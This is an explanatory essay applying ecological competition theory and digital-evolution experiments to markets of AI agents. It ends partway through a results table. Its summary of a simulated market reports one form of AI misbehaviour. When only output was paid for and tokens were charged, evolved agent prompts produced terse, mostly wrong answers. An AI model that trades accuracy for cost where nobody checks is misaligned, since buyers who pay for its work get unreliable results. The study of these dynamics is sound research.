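Ecologists often credit Gause with the general rule, though Hardin objected that Gause never stated it clearly and had himself credited Lotka and Volterra. Hardin's own version was "Complete competitors cannot coexist." He spelled out what it means in three conditions:

1. The two populations don't interbreed and occupy the same ecological niche, meaning that they "do the same thing".
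2. They live in the same territory.
3. One multiplies even slightly faster than the other.

If all three hold, the faster population eventually displaces the slower one completely. Hardin called this the weak form because it applies only if the rates differ. He wrote that in practice people use a stronger form, which assumes the rates always differ on the grounds that no two things in the real world are precisely equal.

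Hardin also argued that no experiment could refute the principle. If an ecologist puts two similar species together and one dies out, the principle seems confirmed. If both survive, an ecologist who believes in the principle concludes that their niches must differ and looks for the difference. Hardin admitted that this looks circular, but compared it to Newton's first law of motion, which nobody can test in isolation because no object is free of all forces. He thought the principle was useful because it leads people to look for an explanation whenever competitors coexist. The ornithologist David Lack looked for such an explanation for three species of ground finch that shared the same Galápagos islands. He had dismissed the differences between their beaks as unimportant for feeding, but changed his mind after he accepted that something must be keeping the species from competing.

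A reply in *Science* the same year, *Competitive Exclusion* (1960), found little justification for the principle as usually formulated and warned that such a "trite maxim" could lead people to neglect important evidence. The warning applies to AI agents too. If two translation agents both still have customers after three years, the principle can't be used to tell whether they occupy different niches or one is losing very slowly.

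Another reason for caution in applying the principle to markets is that Hardin justified it partly with the conventional wisdom of mainstream economics, as Simha (2022) observes. Hardin claimed that any competitor knows unrestrained competition will leave only one victor, and that weaker firms therefore form cartels, lobby for protective laws or sell a slightly different product. Citing the exclusion principle as independent biological evidence that one AI agent will take a whole market therefore means, to some extent, citing an old belief about markets.

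### The least that each kind can live on

Under the exclusion principle, one of two complete competitors will lose, but the principle doesn't predict which. The ecologist David Tilman proposed a rule for predicting the winner when a single resource limits all the competitors. Each kind has a resource level, written R*, at which it gains just enough to replace its losses. Its population grows above that level and shrinks below it. The kind with the lowest R* wins, because it keeps growing until it has drawn the resource down below what its rivals need to maintain themselves.

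In the simplest model, each kind's growth per individual is aR − d, where R is the amount of resource available, a is how efficiently the kind takes it up, and d is the rate at which individuals are lost. Setting this to zero gives R* = d/a.

Suppose the resource is the pool of open translation jobs, and that each copy of A wins 2% as many jobs a day as there are in the pool, while each copy of B wins 1% as many. A copy of A needs 10 jobs a day to pay for its computing, and a copy of B needs 3. R* is then 500 open jobs for A and 300 for B. If A has the marketplace to itself, it grows until 500 jobs are left open. A copy of B can win 5 of those a day, which is more than it needs, so B grows. Once B has brought the pool down to 300, a copy of A wins only 6 jobs a day and can't cover its costs. B displaces A even though A is twice as good at winning jobs. (A's R* plays the same part as a break-even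 price.)

The order of arrival makes no difference here. B can enter even when A is already established, but an established B leaves the pool too small for A. A less efficient incumbent that competes for shared demand therefore needs some other protection to survive, such as the reviews or exclusive contracts described earlier.

Gause's experiments fit the rule fairly well. If we spread his daily removal of a tenth of the animals evenly over the day, his growth rates imply that *P. aurelia* needed about 9% of the food capacity unclaimed to maintain itself, and *P. caudatum* about 13%. Many later experiments with plankton have also found that the species with the lowest R* comes to dominate. Fewer experiments have tested larger organisms, partly because it is hard to make only one resource scarce.

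Tilman's rule also assumes that individuals draw on the resource roughly in proportion to their size. This assumption fails when a tall plant shades its neighbours and takes far more than its share of the light. It would also fail in a marketplace that sends nearly all its jobs to the top-ranked agent, where the agent that could survive on the fewest open jobs might never be offered one.

### Chance

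All the equations so far treat populations as continuous quantities, so a kind with an advantage always grows. Real newcomers often start as one or two copies, which can fail through bad luck. The standard way to model this chance is the Moran process, which Patrick Moran proposed in 1958. It keeps the population fixed at N individuals. At each step, one individual, chosen with probability proportional to its fitness, copies itself, and the copy replaces an individual picked at random.

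Suppose one newcomer has fitness r and everyone else has fitness 1. (This r is a ratio, unlike the growth rates above.) The process ends when the newcomer's kind either dies out or reaches fixation, meaning that everyone is of that kind. Each time the number of newcomers changes, it is r times as likely to rise by one as to fall by one. As *On the Fixation Probability of Superstars* (2012) explains, this makes the contest a biased random walk, like the fortunes of a gambler who starts with one chip and bets on a slightly loaded coin.

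To find the probability of fixation, let φᵢ be the chance of eventual takeover when there are i newcomers. The bias means that each extra newcomer adds less than the one before: going from i to i + 1 raises the chance by 1/r times as much as going from i − 1 to i did. The chance is 0 with no newcomers and 1 with N of them, so all these increases must add up to 1:

φ₁ × (1 + 1/r + 1/r² + … + 1/r^(N−1)) = 1

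Summing the series gives the fixation probability of a single newcomer:

φ₁ = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)

When r is exactly 1, this formula is undefined, but the sum gives 1/N. *Fast and asymptotic computation of the fixation probability for Moran processes* (2015) derives the same result.

For a newcomer that is 10% fitter in a population of 100, r is 1.1 and N is 100. The numerator is 0.0909 and the denominator is almost 1, so the newcomer's kind takes over about 9% of the time, compared with 1% for a newcomer with no advantage. It disappears the other 91% of the time, and 48% of all such newcomers disappear the first time their number changes.

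The first calculation in this section had a newcomer starting at 1% and reaching 99% in 92 weeks. In a population of 100, 1% is a single copy, which will probably fail. In a population of 10,000, it is 100 copies, and the chance that all of them are lost is less than one in ten thousand. The growth-ratio calculation is therefore reliable only once the newcomer has a fair number of copies. With r at 1.1 and a population of 100, a newcomer takes over in 61% of cases if it starts with 10 copies, 85% if it starts with 20, and 99% if it starts with 50.

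A worse competitor can also win by luck, but mostly in small populations. A single newcomer that is 10% *less* fit takes over a population of 10 about 6% of the time. In a population of 100, its chance is about three in a million.

Laboratory contests can be unpredictable too. For more than a decade, Thomas Park and his colleagues kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species always eliminated the other, but under some conditions the winner varied. Hardin, who described the experiments, thought it far from clear how to interpret this, since the researchers may have been unable to hold conditions steady enough. Either way, one contest between two AI agents is weak evidence about which would win the next.

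### How much of this applies to AI agents

The most doubtful assumption is that an advantage lasts. The growth-ratio formula uses the sum of the weekly differences, so a lead that disappears stops adding to the total. If A starts at 1% of the population and has a 10% weekly advantage for 26 weeks, it reaches 12%. If B's owner then installs the same model that A uses, the two grow at the same rate and A stays at 12%. If B gains a 10% weekly advantage for the next 26 weeks, A falls back to 1%.

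Developers also retire models before slow contests can finish. Anthropic removed seven Claude models dated between October 2024 and September 2025 from its API after twelve to sixteen months. In that time, a newcomer with a 10% weekly advantage would grow from 1% to between 65% and 91% of the population, while one with a 1% advantage would reach only about 2%. To get from 1% to 99% within a year, a model would need an advantage of nearly 18% a week. The idea that any advantage, however small, ends in exclusion is therefore of little use for predicting contests between individual models. It may still apply to a longer-lasting competitor, such as an agent that keeps its customers through several changes of model, but only if that competitor stays ahead on average.

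Expanding resources affect B's survival more than its share. Suppose the total number of copies grows by 5% a week while A keeps its 10% advantage. B's own growth rate is then 5% minus a tenth of A's share. B grows until A has half the population, which takes 46 weeks, and then starts to shrink. If the total grows by more than 10% a week, B never shrinks, although its share still heads toward zero. This resembles the first five days of Gause's experiment, when both species were increasing on unclaimed food. B's owner can't infer from rising sales that B is safe, because the losses may begin only when growth in demand slows.

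Fast copying mainly changes the role of chance. An owner can start 50 copies of a new agent in an afternoon and skip the stage at which most biological newcomers die out. But the Moran formula assumes that copies survive or fail independently, and 50 copies of one agent share flaws and an owner. They disappear together if a bug makes them all fail on the same document or the owner runs out of money. Displacement can still be slow, because once there are enough copies to handle every job on offer, A can grow only as quickly as buyers reconsider whom to hire.

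Exclusion requires competitors to do the same thing in the same place. Agents on a single marketplace can meet this requirement more easily than species in a pond, since two agents can bid for the same job. But agents can also move to different work more easily. A species usually needs many generations to change its diet, whereas B's owner can rewrite its instructions and have it bid for patent work the next morning. Exclusion is therefore more plausible for one pool of work than for an agent's whole business.

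Finally, extinction is permanent in these models, but an owner who has kept B's weights can relaunch it. Repeated attempts help a newcomer that has a real advantage. If an owner launches one copy with 10% higher fitness into a population of 100, and relaunches it after every failure, the copy has about a 90% chance of taking over within 24 tries. A copy with 10% lower fitness would have less than a one in ten thousand chance of taking over within 24 tries.

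## When the cheaper or simpler agent wins

In the R* rule example, translation agent B displaced A even though A won jobs twice as fast, because each copy of B needed fewer jobs to keep running. Something similar can happen when agents compete on price. If buyers take the cheapest offer, the agent that can cover its costs at the lowest price can take work from all the others. A more capable agent saves money by failing less often, but it usually costs more to run, and the extra cost can outweigh the savings.

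### The break-even price

Suppose that each attempt at a job costs an agent's owner c and succeeds with probability q. After a success, the buyer pays p. After a failure, the buyer pays nothing and the owner loses a further F, which might be compensation, a fine or the future business of an annoyed customer. The owner's average profit per attempt is

qp − c − (1 − q)F

The break-even price is the value of p that makes this zero:

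p = (c + (1 − q)F) / q

A strong agent might cost $0.50 per attempt and succeed 95% of the time, while a weak one costs $0.05 and succeeds 60% of the time.

| Cost of a failure (F) | Strong agent's break-even price | Weak agent's break-even price |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.53 | $0.08 |
| $0.50 | $0.55 | $0.42 |
| $0.72 | $0.56 | $0.56 |
| $1 | $0.58 | $0.75 |
| $5 | $0.79 | $3.42 |

The strong agent can undercut the weak one only when a failure costs more than about $0.72. If we write c₁ and q₁ for the strong agent and c₂ and q₂ for the weak one, the two prices are equal when

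F = (c₁q₂ − c₂q₁) / (q₁ − q₂)

This threshold is sensitive to improvements in either agent. If the weak agent's success rate goes from 60% to 80%, the threshold rises to $2.35, because the strong agent prevents fewer failures at the same cost. If the strong agent's cost halves instead, the threshold falls to $0.29. Once the strong agent costs less than about $0.08 per attempt, it wins even when failures carry no penalty.

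We therefore can't predict from a capability test which agent will displace the other. The gap in success rates is 35 percentage points in every row of the table, but the winner changes with the cost of failure, which depends on the job. A mistake in a phone case's description may well cost less than $0.72, while a wrong dosage on a medicine label can cost far more.

### Accuracy that nobody paid for

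The formula assumes that buyers pay only for correct answers. If they pay for any answer and impose no penalty, q drops out and the break-even price is c. The weak agent then wins at $0.05 against $0.50, however bad its work is.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to a population of agents under a rule like that. Each run began with 20 agents that all used the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and earned 100 units of currency for submitting any number at all.

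Agents started with 1,000 units and went bankrupt when their balance fell below zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then created a replacement by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors, chosen at random, "with variation". The agents never learned the payment rule, their own results or that they could go bankrupt, so they couldn't take any of this into account when planning.

The experimenters ran two markets. In one, they fined an agent 500 units for each wrong answer and set no limit on how much it wrote. In the other, they ignored errors but charged 1 unit for each token the agent wrote (a token is a word or part of a word). They also ran a neutral control without money. Each round, they removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. They ran each condition ten times.

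| Average over ten runs | Errors fined | Tokens charged | Neutral control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first round to last | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first round to last | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Largest lineage's share at the end | 47% | 93% | 32% |

Accuracy collapsed in the second market, even though nothing there rewarded wrong answers, because accuracy depended on token use. With the model's separate thinking mode switched off, the agents did long multiplication by writing out the steps. Agents that skipped the steps saved money but usually got the answer wrong. Evolutionary biologists call traits correlated when they share a mechanism, so that selection on one also changes the other. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. It was nearly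 as high in the neutral control, at 0.78, which shows that it came from the model and not from the market.

By the final rounds, the agents' prompts contained instructions that nobody had deliberately written. Agents in the market with fines had instructions to double-check their calculations, and one in the market with token charges had the instruction "Silence is mandatory".

The fall in accuracy to 10% is better evidence of selection than the rise to 94%. Rewriting a prompt may tend to make it more elaborate and so more accurate, which could explain some of the rise but not the fall. Accuracy in the neutral control went up by 29 percentage points, about half as much as in the market with fines. With only ten runs, that change wasn't statistically significant, but Pilgrim and colleagues couldn't rule out such a tendency. The final accuracy in the market with fines was still significantly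 higher than in the control.

In eight of the ten runs with token charges, every agent at the end descended from a single founder, which never happened in the control. But the control also lost about 13 of its 20 founding lineages by chance, so a lineage's disappearance doesn't show that anything was wrong with it. The number of lineages left also depends on turnover. The market with fines replaced an average of 0.74 agents a round, compared with about 2 in the other two conditions, so its lineages had fewer opportunities to die out.

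Selection also hadn't finished after 25 rounds. The average agent in the market with token charges was still spending 160 units to earn 100. With more rounds, even terser prompts would presumably have spread.

All the agents used the same model, so the experiment shows terse instructions replacing careful ones, not a weak model replacing a strong one. The agents also did not take income from one another. Each agent went bankrupt because of its own spending or mistakes, and agents competed only to have their prompts copied into vacant places. In that respect the experiment resembles an evolutionary algorithm more than the translation marketplace. The link between brevity and error may also be weaker in other settings, since an agent with a calculator could be both brief and correct.

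Pilgrim and colleagues didn't run a market that charged for both errors and tokens, but their final averages allow a rough guess. With a fine of F units, a careful agent would lose 443 + 0.06F a round before pay, and a terse agent would lose 160 + 0.90F. The careful agent does better if the fine exceeds about 337 units. At the experiment's fine of 500 and pay of 100 a round, both would still go bankrupt, but the terse agent would do so sooner.

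### Larger models on an energy budget

Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, compared agents that did use different models. Five agents spent up to 30 rounds choosing among multiple-choice questions, with 12 new ones each round. A correct answer earned 200, 500 or 800 units of energy depending on difficulty, and agents that solved the same question split the reward. A wrong answer earned nothing. Each time an agent generated text, it paid

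C = k × T × S^α

where T is the number of tokens, S is the size of its model in billions of parameters (its weights), k is 0.015 and α is 0.5. Since α makes the charge grow with the square root of size, an agent with a 9-billion-parameter model paid 1.5 times as much per token as one with a 4-billion-parameter model. An agent whose energy ran out stopped working unless another agent donated some.

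The table gives averages over five runs in which each agent had instructions to maximise its own energy. The last column comes from separate runs in which α was zero, so every agent spent the same amount of energy per token.

| Model | Billions of parameters | Rounds active, out of 30 | Energy earned per unit spent | Earned per unit spent, no size penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 4 | 30.0 | 1.39 | 2.67 |
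| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 4 | 30.0 | 1.13 | 2.13 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 | 30.0 | 1.42 | 2.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 14.0 | 0.55 | 1.74 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 | 5.2 | 0.38 | 1.51 |

The three small models survived every run, while the two larger ones always ran out of energy. The higher energy charge per token for larger models explains only part of the difference. The 9-billion-parameter model used 3.2 to 4.3 times as much energy per round as the small ones, but only 1.5 times as much per token. It must therefore have written about 10,000 tokens a round, compared with 3,500 to 4,700 for the small models.

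Without the size penalty, no agent ran out of energy. Hansen and colleagues write in their abstract that larger models spend more energy than they gain even when energy use per token doesn't depend on size, but in their own results all five agents gained more than they spent (a ratio above 1). The ratio also makes the largest model look worse than it was. If we multiply each agent's average spending by its average ratio, the 9-billion-parameter model earned about 230 units a round, more than any other agent, and kept almost 80 of them. Nemotron kept about 60. The largest model therefore earned enough to support itself, but not enough to cover the size penalty on every token as well.

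Its survival also depended on how much text the rules required. Every round opened with a discussion in which each agent recommended an action to every other agent, which used up tokens. When the experimenters removed the discussion, the 8-billion model stayed active for 27.2 rounds on average instead of 14.0, and the 9-billion model for 15.6 instead of 5.2.

In another set of runs, the agents were told to maximise the group's total energy, and some of the small models supported the larger ones. Donations made up 29% of Gemma's actions, and nearly all donations went to the two larger models. The 8-billion model's active time rose to 19.2 rounds and the 9-billion model's to 10.4, but Gemma now ran out of energy in two of the five runs and Qwen3.5-4B in one. No agent earned more energy than it spent, counting donations as spending. Donations kept the larger models active for longer but didn't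 make them any better at earning the energy they used, much as an owner with other income can keep an unprofitable agent on a marketplace.

These results can't reliably predict how the most capable commercial agents would fare, because the "larger" models had only 8 to 9 billion parameters and the experimenters ran all five models locally. Size is also an imperfect measure of capability. Qwen3.5-4B belongs to a later generation than Qwen3-8B and may be as good or better at some of the questions. Hansen and colleagues tested one model of each kind, with five runs per setting, and caution that some of the differences may be due to particular models rather than size.

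It is also unclear how much of this was displacement, because no run tested the larger models without rivals, and they might have run out of energy anyway. Halving the number of questions should have increased competition, but only the 8-billion model's average fell, from 14.0 active rounds to 9.2, while the 9-billion model's rose from 5.2 to 7.2.

### How the rules can favour short programs

The size exponent in the Energy Society has a counterpart in Tierra, a much older experiment described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991). Tierra was a simulated computer whose memory Ray filled with self-copying programs. He wrote the first program, which was 80 instructions long, and random errors in copying and execution produced variants. The programs competed for memory and processor time. When memory was nearly full, the system deleted programs, generally starting with older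 and more error-prone ones.

Ray could make processor time depend on a program's length raised to a chosen power. With a power of 1, a program twice as long got twice as much time, so neither long nor short programs had an advantage. With a power below 1, short programs got more time per instruction. Giving every program the same amount of time strongly favoured short ones, because they had fewer instructions to copy.

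Simpler programs had an advantage in Tierra only when Ray allocated processor time in a way that favoured them. Ray's *Evolutionary Optimization* (1995) describes a program that evolved under selection for small size. It had 22 instructions and could copy itself in 146 processor cycles, while its 80-instruction ancestor needed 839. When the rule was neutral about size, programs of about 80 instructions dominated several long runs for hundreds of millions of steps, and then programs of 400 to 800 instructions took over within one or two million steps. One run that favoured large programs produced some with more than 23,000 instructions.

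Short programs could even beat programs that copied more efficiently. Ray's *Complex Structures* (1995) reports runs with a different instruction set, in which one program of 43 instructions evolved a copying loop that used 3.33 cycles per instruction copied. A program of 24 instructions used 3.96, but because it was shorter, it needed only 95 cycles to copy itself, compared with 143 for the longer program. The two evolved in separate runs, so they never competed, but with equal shares of processor time the shorter one would have multiplied faster.

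Ray also had Tierra programs compete in pairs with mutation switched off. A program of 79 instructions coexisted in a stable cycle with one of 80, but eventually eliminated one of 93. It eliminated one of 89 much sooner, in under a million steps, because the 89-instruction program executed about 40% more instructions than normal to copy itself.

The best-known short programs in Tierra were parasites, which saved instructions by using other programs' code. A single error could change the marker in the middle of the ancestor so that the program treated it as the end. Its offspring then had only the first 45 instructions, without the copying code, and couldn't reproduce alone. But Tierra let programs execute each other's code, so the parasite could run the copying instructions of a nearby ancestor, and it multiplied faster because it had less to copy.

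This didn't lead to exclusion, because the parasite needed its rival. When complete programs became scarce, most parasites couldn't find copying code close enough to use, so they died off and the complete programs recovered. The two rose and fell in cycles for as long as Ray kept them together. A translation agent that copied its glossaries from A instead of building its own might have the same advantage and the same dependence, because driving A out of the marketplace would leave it with nothing to copy.

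Some programs also evolved defences. Some 79-instruction programs resisted the original parasite, but a 51-instruction parasite later appeared that could use them. Other programs, which Ray called hyper-parasites, captured the processor time of any parasite that tried to run their code and used that time to copy themselves. They drove the parasites extinct. Hyper-parasites were as long as the ancestor, so the more elaborate program won in an environment that had previously favoured short ones.

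### Speed against robustness

So far, the simpler agent has won by using fewer resources. A slower copier can also win because more of its copies work. *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest* (Wilke et al., 2001) demonstrated this in Avida, another system of self-copying programs. Wilke and colleagues evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestral programs, one with four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the dominant program from the low-rate population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as the dominant program from the high-rate population.

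They then made the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the slower program won once the mutation rate was high enough.

A simplified calculation shows why. Let U be the average number of mutations in each new copy, and h the share of mutations that ruin a program. If mutations occur independently, a copy escapes ruin with probability e^(−hU), so a program with copying speed s produces working copies at the rate

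s × e^(−hU)

Suppose the fast program has a speed of 1.5 and 80% of mutations ruin it, while the slow one has a speed of 1 and only 30% do. With one mutation in every five copies, the fast program produces working copies at a rate of 1.28 and the slow one at 0.94. With two mutations per copy, the rates are 0.30 and 0.55. The slow program produces working copies faster once there are more than about 0.81 mutations per copy.

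The phrase "survival of the flattest" comes from picturing each possible program as a point on a landscape, where height represents copying speed. The fast program is on a tall, narrow peak, so almost any mutation makes its offspring much slower. The slow program is on lower, flatter ground, where most of its mutated offspring copy nearly as fast as it does.

Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005), in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, repeated the 12 competitions and confirmed the result under the original conditions. They also found that the mutation rate at which the winner changed depended on the random starting values. The original experiments had reused one fixed set of these values for each pair. When Comas and colleagues drew new values for every competition, the average mutation rate needed for the slower program to win rose from 1.39 to 2.05 per copy, and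 one of the 12 pairs showed no clear pattern.

Robustness doesn't always win, even at high mutation rates. *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies* describes simulated competitions between "flat" and "steep" populations with comparable overall replication rates. The steep populations won all but one of the pairings. By contrast, *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* reports that neural networks that copy themselves with frequent mutations became more robust as they evolved, with lethal mutations becoming rarer.

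An AI agent's closest equivalent to a mutation is a change in its prompt, tools or underlying model. Owners can't control all of these changes, since developers have been retiring models after little more than a year. An agent whose elaborate instructions depend on one model's quirks might outperform a plainer agent until that model is retired, and then do worse. The comparison with Avida is loose, though, because an owner can test a new version before installing it and keep the old one if the new one fails. The comparison is closer in cases like the arithmetic market, where a program rewrote the prompts and nobody checked them before use.

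### Can checking the work restore the advantage?

If the weaker agent wins because buyers pay for bad answers, the obvious remedy is for buyers to check the answers. The arithmetic market offers some support for this, since the market where accuracy rose to 94% differed from the one that paid for any answer only in fining errors. Pilgrim and colleagues think that poor performers are less likely to succeed where someone verifies the work, but they add that in some fields nobody can, or nobody does.

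But checking answers isn't enough by itself to give larger models the advantage. In the Energy Society, a program compared every answer with a key and rewarded only correct ones, yet the larger models still ran out of energy. An agent that answered wrongly used up tokens and missed the reward, but faced no other penalty.

The first row of the break-even table shows the same thing. If checks are free and perfect, and failure carries no penalty, the buyer can keep asking the weak agent until it gets the job right. That takes 1.67 attempts on average and costs about $0.08, compared with $0.53 for the strong agent. Free verification therefore *helps* the weak agent compete for any buyer who can wait, because the buyer can discard failed attempts.

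The expense of dealing with failures favours the strong agent. Suppose checking an answer costs the buyer v, so each attempt costs c + v. The strong agent is then cheaper whenever v + F is more than $0.72. If a human reviewer charges $1 per answer and failures carry no other penalty, a correct answer costs $1.58 from the strong agent and $1.75 from the weak one, because the weak agent needs more reviews for each success.

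Repeated attempts also help only if their results can vary. If the weak agent fails on the same 40% of jobs every time, retrying won't get those jobs done. The strong agent could then keep the hard jobs and lose the easy ones, which would divide the work by difficulty and price.

Many buyers will check only a sample of answers. Suppose a buyer checks one answer in ten, pays for the other nine unseen, and charges the agent's owner a penalty for each failure found. For the strong agent to have the lower break-even price, the penalty must then be about $12.30, or 17 times the penalty needed when the buyer checks everything. The multiple is more than ten because the weak agent is now also paid for the bad answers that nobody catches. In the arithmetic market, the fine for an error was five times the payment for an answer, and the experimenters caught every error. An ordinary customer might struggle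 to impose anything comparable.

A buyer who can't judge individual answers may still know how often each agent fails, from published tests or from other customers. Suppose the buyer pays for every answer at cost, and a wrong answer leaves them worse off by H than a right one would. The strong agent's total cost to the buyer is $0.50 + 0.05H and the weak one's is $0.05 + 0.40H, so the strong agent is the better choice if H is more than about $1.29. Knowing the failure rates could be enough for someone to choose an agent to translate into a language they can't read, provided the rates were measured on documents like theirs.

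## When the winner depends on who else is competing

An agent's results often depend on who else is competing, although the break-even calculation treated each agent's cost and success rate as fixed. A hard bargainer, for example, can do well among agreeable rivals and badly among other hard bargainers, so it can do best when its kind is rare. This is called frequency dependence. It also appeared in the marketplace that ranked translators by past reviews, but there a translator did better the more copies of it there were.

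### Grabbers and sharers

Suppose a marketplace repeatedly picks two translation agents at random and offers them a $10 job. Sharers split the job with their partner, while grabbers insist on all of it. A grabber paired with a sharer gets the full $10. Two grabbers undercut each other and waste computing time on rival drafts, so each loses $2 on average.

| | Paired with a grabber | Paired with a sharer |
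|---|---|---|
| A grabber earns | −$2 | $10 |
| A sharer earns | $0 | $5 |

Let x be the fraction of agents that are grabbers. A grabber earns 10 − 12x on average, and a sharer earns 5 − 5x. When grabbers are rare, they earn about twice as much as sharers, but when nearly all agents are grabbers, the grabbers lose money while the sharers break even.

The replicator equation turns these earnings into changes in the population. For each kind i,

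dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ × (fᵢ − f̄)

where xᵢ is the kind's share of the population, fᵢ is its average payoff against the current mix, and f̄ is the average payoff of the whole population. A kind that earns more than average gains share, and one that earns less loses it. If the gap between two kinds' payoffs never changed, this would give the same result as the growth-ratio formula for A and B. Here the gap does change, and the equation for grabbers becomes

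dx/dt = x(1 − x)(5 − 7x)

Grabbers spread while x is below 5/7 and decline when it is above, so the population settles at about 71% grabbers. Each agent then earns an average of $1.43 per job, compared with $5 if all were sharers. This happens because selection favours whichever kind earns more at the moment, even when the spread of that kind lowers average earnings.

Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if a few rivals playing anything else can't spread in a population that already plays it. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the idea in 1973. If E(S, T) is what strategy S earns against strategy T, then S is evolutionarily stable when one of these holds for every alternative T:

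1. E(S, S) is greater than E(T, S).
2. E(S, S) equals E(T, S), and E(S, T) is greater than E(T, T).

The first condition covers most cases because a rare newcomer nearly always meets residents. The second breaks ties based on the few encounters that involve one or two newcomers.

Neither strategy in the table is stable. Grabbers can invade a population of sharers because a grabber who meets a sharer makes $10, while a sharer who meets a sharer makes $5. Sharers can invade a population of grabbers because a sharer who meets a grabber makes nothing, while a grabber who meets a grabber loses $2. But if two grabbers made $1 each instead of losing $2, grabbing would be stable and take over completely. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by grabbing, whatever the other does, yet both earn more if they both share than if they both grab.

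In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had small language models, the largest with 410 million parameters, play a game in which the best move depends on what the other agents do. In each round, seven agents either tried to use a shared resource or held back. If the resource could serve everyone who tried, those agents gained a point and the others lost one. If too many tried, the scores were reversed. When the resource could serve more than about half the agents, populations of diverse models that learned from their results overloaded it least. When it could serve fewer, they did worse than a calculated baseline in which every agent chose at random. Johnson neither copied nor removed agents, so the experiment illustrates the payoffs but not displacement.

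### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Suppose three translation agents differ in price, speed and accuracy, and a third of buyers care only about each.

| | Price | Speed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Best | Worst | Middle |
| Agent B | Middle | Best | Worst |
| Agent C | Worst | Middle | Best |

If only A and B are on offer, A wins the two thirds of jobs where the buyer cares about price or accuracy. B beats C by the same margin, on price and speed. But C beats A on speed and accuracy.

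No single ranking of capability can describe results in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A ranking that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C, which wrongly predicts that A beats C. Every other order also gets at least one pairing wrong. An accuracy test would rank the agents C, A, B, and so wrongly predict that C beats B. Measuring accuracy more carefully wouldn't help, because the error comes from reducing the three agents to one scale.

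The effect of a newcomer is also hard to predict from such a scale. Suppose A wins two thirds of the jobs in the marketplace and B wins one third. C then arrives, all three bid for every job, and each wins the buyers who care about what it does best. C displaces only A, the stronger incumbent, which drops to one third of the jobs while B keeps its third.

If the marketplace instead shows each buyer only two agents at random, the three kinds can rise and fall in a cycle. When A is common, C mostly meets A and grows. That helps B, whose growth then helps A. Under the replicator equation, these cycles repeat forever. In a finite population, one kind eventually dies out by chance, and the likely survivor is the kind it used to beat. If A dies out first, for example, B is left with C, which it beats.

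### The three-person duel

Pairwise results can fail to predict the winner even when they give a consistent ranking. In a three-person pistol duel, for example, the weakest shot hits 1/3 of the time, the middle one 2/3, and the strongest always. They take turns firing, from weakest to strongest, until only one is alive. Each may aim at either opponent or miss on purpose.

If any two of the three shooters fought alone and tossed a coin to decide who fired first, the more accurate one would be more likely to win. When all three fight, the least accurate has the best chance of surviving, provided that the first shot is a deliberate miss.

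After that miss, the middle shooter aims at the strongest, who would otherwise shoot the middle shooter next. There are two possibilities:

1. With probability 2/3, the shot hits. The weakest now faces the middle shooter and fires first. The weakest wins this duel with probability w, where w = 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/3)w, since both must miss for it to start again. So w is 3/7.
2. With probability 1/3, the shot misses. The strongest kills the middle shooter, and the weakest gets one shot at the strongest, which hits with probability 1/3. If it misses, the weakest dies.

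The weakest therefore survives with probability

(2/3 × 3/7) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 25/63

The middle shooter survives only by winning the duel in the first case, with probability 2/3 × 4/7, or 24/63. The strongest survives only in the second case, with probability 1/3 × 2/3, or 14/63.

The weakest shooter has the best chance of winning if it deliberately misses its first shot. Doing so gives it a 40% chance, compared with 31% if it aims at the strongest. If it hits the strongest, the middle shooter fires next, and the weakest's chance falls to 1/7. If it hits the middle shooter, the strongest fires next and never misses, so the weakest is certain to lose.

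The result depends heavily on the rules.

| Rules | Weakest survives | Middle survives | Strongest survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest fires first and may miss on purpose | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| Weakest fires first, but everyone must aim at someone | 31% | 54% | 15% |
| Weakest fires first, and everyone picks targets at random | 16% | 34% | 50% |
| Strongest fires first | 33% | 0% | 67% |

In the third row, the ranking follows skill again. This suggests that the strongest duelist suffers mainly because the others can choose whom to attack and have good reason to choose the most dangerous rival. A translation agent that simply bids for jobs can't target one rival, because a low price takes work from every other bidder. The duel is a better guide where agents can single out a rival, for example by pursuing its largest client.

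### Prisoner's dilemma tournaments

Experiments with language models differ in whether selection takes place. In some, researchers let models play, record what each earns, and calculate which kind would spread, without copying or removing any agents. In others, they give successful kinds more copies and let the changed population play again, as Pilgrim and colleagues did in the arithmetic market. A calculation can cover thousands of generations with little computing, but it assumes that agents would keep behaving as they did when the researchers measured them.

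Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, changed the population of players. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, players earned 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 5 and the other earned nothing. The match had a fixed probability of ending after each round, which the models knew. A lower probability gives a player more time to punish an opponent for defecting.

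Six of the seven tournaments began with 24 agents, two copies each of ten simple programs and two language models. After all the agents had played each other, the experimenters divided each kind's average score per move by the average for all kinds. They multiplied that kind's number of copies by the square of this ratio, rounded the result, and adjusted the counts to total 24 again. They repeated this until the population had played five times.

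| Models | Chance of ending after each round | OpenAI copies | Google copies | Most common at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10% | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 | Win-stay, lose-shift (6) |
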